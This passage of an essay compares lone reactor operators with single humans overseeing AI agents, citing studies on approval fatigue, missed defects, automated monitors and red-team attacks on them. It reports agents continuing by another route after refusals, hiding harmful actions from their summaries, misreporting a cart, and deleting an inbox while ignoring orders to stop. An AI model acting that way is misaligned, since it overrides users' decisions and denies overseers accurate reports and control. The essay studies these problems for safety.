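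The tests, like NASA's crew-size models, were also designed to find overload. A workload of 13 out of 100 is a good result for a busy emergency, but a position that is so quiet in the worst scenarios will be even quieter on an ordinary night, when boredom and complacency are more likely problems than overload. Unlike a crew of three, a lone operator would have no one to talk to and no one checking on them. Neither NuScale's tests nor the NRC's criteria measured how that person would do after a month of quiet shifts.

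### Unplanned events, simultaneous faults and sabotage

Real accidents seldom follow the scenario. Bley's example is the 2010 fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina, where seven existing faults and other conditions affected what happened or how the operators saw it. An electrical fault spread in a way the operators could not have diagnosed in the first seconds. They failed to recognise that the reactor was cooling too quickly, because the event resembled one they had practised. Resetting a relay then had an effect they did not expect, because their training department had given them wrong information.

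More people in the room would not necessarily have helped, because they would have had the same training. Bley himself says that reports of such events cannot prove that an independent observer would have led to a good outcome. NuScale's better answer is to make diagnosis less important by training operators to shut down any module that becomes confusing, leave it to cool passively, and turn to the others. This works well if the operator realises that something is wrong and the displays correctly show whether the module is cooling.

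A fault that affects several modules is harder for one person to handle than for three. In the worked example, adding water to one module took 20 minutes. If two modules needed water, a lone operator would take 40 minutes, which exceeds the 30-minute limit, while two operators working at the same time would take 20. With 90 minutes available, the lone operator could add water to four modules. NuScale's condition that one person can perform each important action does not guarantee that one person can perform it on several modules in time.

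Two modules are very unlikely to lose several safety systems at once by coincidence. But an earthquake, a flood or an error in shared software could affect both, and then multiplying the small separate probabilities no longer gives the chance that both fail. The advisory committee therefore said that when somebody applies to build a plant, it would look at whether each module's protection and safety displays are independent.

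Sabotage makes such coincidences more likely, because an attacker can choose which systems to disable. A risk assessment based on equipment failure rates captures little of this risk, and none of the three themes behind NuScale's scenarios was a deliberate attack. A lone operator could also be the attacker, as on the Germanwings flight, or the only person an attacker has to overpower. Passive cooling limits the harm anyone can do from the control panel, but someone with tools and several undisturbed hours might be able to damage the cooling system itself. At an unstaffed site, how quickly guards or police arrive may therefore matter more than the number of operators.

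## One person overseeing AI agents

NuScale had to test crews of three in a simulator before it could plan on three operators, but someone who wants to oversee AI agents usually just installs a program and starts. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result and plans again. The software around the model can pause the loop until a person approves the next step.

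In 2026, one person usually gives an agent a task, approves some of its actions and reads a summary at the end. That person may be running several agents or busy with something else. Software developers have gone furthest with this arrangement. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that software engineering made up nearly half of the actions by agents built on the company's Claude models. Anthropic says people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Usually nobody else checks the agent while it runs, so the user is a lone operator even when colleagues are nearby.

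Claude Code used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would make most of those decisions for individual and team subscribers from 14 August. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that, in five commercial agents, the main alternative to asking users for repeated approval was often an automated reviewer they had little control over.

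### Approving, watching and reviewing

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers did some of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits and working out a plan with it. After that they could approve its actions one at a time, watch it work, or review the result.

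Approving each action takes a few seconds, but requests are frequent and often interrupt other work. The user also has to work out what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

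Watching an agent act requires continuous attention, and the actions can go by too fast to follow. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example with hidden terms. The supervisors concentrated on the agent's path, noticed less of the rest of the page, and often missed actions while looking back and forth between the agent's written plan and its browser. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were still less likely to fall for the tricks when supervising, because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. Stopping the agent is a good strategy when abandoning the task does little harm.

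A person can review an agent's finished work whenever they have time. But by then the agent has already acted, and the reviewer has to reconstruct what it did from a log or a summary.

### What people approve

Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent, according to the August announcement. These rates don't prove that people were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were safe.

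Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one of the AI agent's requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent of those who saw the command early in the session refused it, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

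This is approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after answering many of them. The size of the effect is less certain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late groups were different people, and the late group may have included more people who click through requests quickly. The testers had no code of their own at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which compares more favorably when people perform poorly.

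People did much better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants had no software background and supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. In the group that had to approve everything, 34 people each answered 18 requests, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They spent 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds per request, and blocked 59.6 percent of the unwanted actions. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

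Differences in how often people saw bad requests may explain much of the gap between 13.6 and 59.6 percent. In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the requests were unwanted, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session. Yan's requests also described each action in plain language and were too few to tire anyone much. Real use is closer to the testers' situation in both respects.

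As people gain experience with an agent, they more often let it run without approving its actions. In Anthropic's usage data, people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Over the same range, the share of turns in which they interrupted the agent rose from about 5 percent to 9 percent. A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to intervening when something looks wrong.

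The rise in interruptions shows that experienced users are still paying some attention, but not how many errors they catch. Common reasons for interrupting were that the agent lacked technical context, was slow or was doing too much. Giving up approvals isn't always a sign of trust, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of 290 reports about agents and file systems involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

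### What people miss in finished work

The most detailed evidence on reviewing comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), a study in which 36 people each used a coding agent to do six short Python programming tasks. The agent's code was correct on two of the tasks. On two others it failed the automatic checks, with a comment that revealed the problem. On the last two it had a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

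Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. They had usually tried to check. In one task, for example, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. The 43 misses happened at different points:

| What the participant did | Misses |
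|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked more, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was not the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In two-thirds of the misses, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. A reminder to check the work would have helped few of these people, since most believed they were already checking it. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

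Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Part of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap doesn't show that participants would have fixed the other defects with five more minutes. Beginners in Python fixed 17 percent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. The fix rate for individual defects ranged from 8 to 75 percent, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

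Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found similar problems with agents that browse the web. In their first study, a participant ordering a pizza believed the agent's log entry that it had put three items in the cart, when the cart held only two. In another task, which was to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets, 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong, most often because the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find.

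The researchers then designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged finished answers with both displays, taking about four minutes per answer. They were right 73 percent of the time with the old display and 77 percent with the new one. Judging by the published averages, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. This suggests that a better display can make people more confident without making them more accurate, although twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

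### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent does the work that used to keep its user in practice. It also produces more than the user can read, so the user starts to take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Developers may then train later agents on users' approvals, which would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Each round of training would make the next agents harder to oversee.

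Much of this is Bainbridge's 1983 argument applied to AI agents. Most of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for lasting harm comes from research on older automation or other uses of AI. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but those people were not supervising an agent. Developers have described feeling distant from code they did not write. Their accounts are useful, but they don't measure how many errors developers miss.

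The October study supports part of the argument. Participants with more programming skill tended to be better at catching defects, so if agents make programmers rusty, their oversight should get worse. One person interviewed beforehand said their coding skills were "getting rusty". However, participants who had used agents more were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects. With only 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

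Some direct evidence therefore supports approval fatigue within a session, while the loss of skill over months or years is still a reasonable prediction. Researchers could test this prediction by planting errors in work that the same people check before and after several months of heavy agent use, and comparing how many they catch with the results of people who kept doing the work by hand.

### How many agents one person can follow

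Fan-out can be calculated for agents as it was for drones. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. If a user needs another 45 seconds to read the result and reply, fan-out is 45 ÷ 45 + 1 = 2.

Long turns seem to let one person run far more agents, but the number depends on how long that person spends reviewing the work. In January, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes. In the October study, people who missed silent defects took 5.8 minutes to review the work, and those who fixed them took 10.8. With 45-minute turns, the faster pace gives a fan-out of 45 ÷ 5.8 + 1, or nearly nine agents, and the slower pace gives about five. Someone running eight agents would have to review at about the speed of the people who missed defects. Even five is optimistic, because the study's tasks were single short functions and an agent can produce much more than that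 in 45 minutes.

Reading time then sets the limit. Let an agent write w words a minute for T minutes, and let its user read r words a minute. Reading everything takes T × w ÷ r minutes, so

fan-out = T ÷ (T × w ÷ r) + 1 = r ÷ w + 1.

Longer runs don't let one person supervise more agents, because they produce proportionally more to read. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 words a minute and the user reads 250. Each ten-minute run then takes 40 minutes to read, and fan-out is 1.25, so the user can supervise only one agent.

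A user supervising five agents at these speeds can read only about 6 percent of what they write, or about 3 percent if the agents become twice as fast. Much of the output is repetitive and nobody needs to read it all, but somebody or something has to choose which 6 percent is worth reading. The agent usually makes that choice, because it writes the summary.

Summaries can leave out what the user needs to know. *SEAM* (November 2026) tested agents on tasks where something on the screen showed that the requested action would harm a person. In its three sets of results, agents that took the harmful action told the user about it less than 5 percent of the time, so a user who read only the closing message would almost never have found out. It is therefore safer to use a summary as a guide to the log than to read it instead of the log.

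### Fewer approvals, planted errors and a second reviewer

If people tire of approving requests, asking them less often should help. Turan (2026) modelled this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 agent actions and a simulated reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64 percent cut that to 42 percent. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the fatigue built into the model.

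The trial with real people is less encouraging. Yan had a second group set standing rules, such as "never delete" or "ask before spending". This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 11, but the group blocked only about 40 percent of unwanted actions, compared with about 60 percent for people who reviewed every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. A third group, for whom an AI model filtered the requests down to ten, blocked 54 percent. Eighteen requests may be too few for fatigue to matter, and Yan did not randomly assign everyone in the rule-setting group. Still, the results don't suggest that people read each request more carefully when there are fewer of them.

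Asking users about larger decisions looks more promising. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. People often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate is better evidence of engagement than of error detection. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing users the plan before consequential work begins and asking again before steps that are irreversible or outside the usual scope.

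An employer could also plant errors regularly to check whether an overseer still catches them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. They have not tested the idea, but the October study offers some support. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent, though by then they had also had more practice. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the contrast is tentative, but it suggests that the effect of a single warning fades quickly and that planted errors would have to be frequent.

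Measuring one person's reliability this way takes many planted errors, because an overseer who catches all 20 out of 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to 14 percent. The errors must also be harmless if someone approves them, which Anthropic ensured by changing only the text on the screen. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results.

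Adding a second human reviewer is the obvious remedy, but it has the least direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues recommend an additional check for consequential actions, again without a trial. The benefit appears to depend on how good the first reviewer is. Two people who each catch 13.6 percent of dangerous commands would together catch 25 percent if their misses were independent, which is still poor. Two reviewers who each fix 39 percent of silent defects would fix up to 63 percent. Correlated misses and social loafing would make the real gain smaller.

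### Automated monitors and reversible actions

The best-tested second reviewer for dangerous commands is another AI model. In Claude Code's version, a fast filter screens each risky action, and a slower check reasons about any it flags. Anthropic designed the monitor to see the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. After blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

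In an early test, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 30 percent. In most of the cases it missed, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. By August, a later version blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89 percent, and its performance did not decline over a session.

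The same data show that the testers would have added little to the monitor. They refused 6 of the 116 commands it let through, but would have refused about 16 if their misses had been independent of the monitor's. Some commands were evidently hard for both to recognise, so the human and machine misses were correlated.

This evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the monitor, though outside firms helped attack it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks trying to get attacks past the monitor, and the changes Anthropic made in response cut the miss rate on such attacks from 12 to 7 percent. The monitor also has a narrower job than the user. It checks whether an action is dangerous and authorised, so it isn't designed to stop an agent from writing billing code that ignores refunds. It can take over the approvals that people do badly and leave them time to review the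 work itself. People find that review hard too, but skill helps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A mistake the overseer misses does less harm if it can be undone. An agent can write a draft instead of sending an email, move a file to a recycle bin instead of deleting it, or show what a command would do before running it. Claude Code's monitor skips file edits inside the user's project because the user can review them later in the version history. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm this prevents, but the mechanism is simple enough to need less evidence than a claim about human attention.

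Anthropic estimated in February that 0.8 percent of agent actions were irreversible. If agents asked permission for only those, a user whose agents take 1,000 actions a day would get about eight requests a day. The estimate came from an AI model looking at actions one at a time, so it may miss steps that do lasting harm in combination. An action can also become irreversible later. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet is easy to correct until somebody makes a payment based on it.

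### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most coding agents fall outside that category. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the rules, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. The rules set no minimum for how many errors an overseer has to catch. A company could give one person a stop button and a training course and still have an overseer who misses most silent defects.

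Article 14 specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, much as the American two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires two people to agree. This makes a wrongful arrest less likely but doesn't help find a suspect the system failed to recognise. Lawmakers can waive the requirement in fields such as policing and border control, which are among the most obvious uses of the technology.

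The Act as adopted in 2024 required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, so companies need to check which date now applies to their systems.

### Help within reach

Evidence from polar stations and submarines applies poorly to this job, because an office worker who oversees agents can sleep at home, ask a colleague or hand the task to someone else. The worker can also pause most agents. Pausing a coding task only delays the work, whereas a solo pilot has to keep flying while a colleague wakes up. Employers therefore have little reason to staff this work like a space mission, at least while the agents' actions are reversible.

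However, pausing an agent only helps if the agent actually stops. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. She was present and had noticed the problem, but her instructions were only messages in a conversation, which the agent could ignore. A reliable stop control has to cut off the agent's access from outside that conversation.

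Human oversight also requires someone to be present. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and has finished work ready for its engineers to review in the morning. During those hours the automated monitor is the main safeguard, as a ship's alarm would be if its only officer were asleep.

An overseer also has to know that help is needed. The participants in the October study who missed silent defects were mostly confident that the code was right, so they would have had no reason to consult a colleague even if one had been available.
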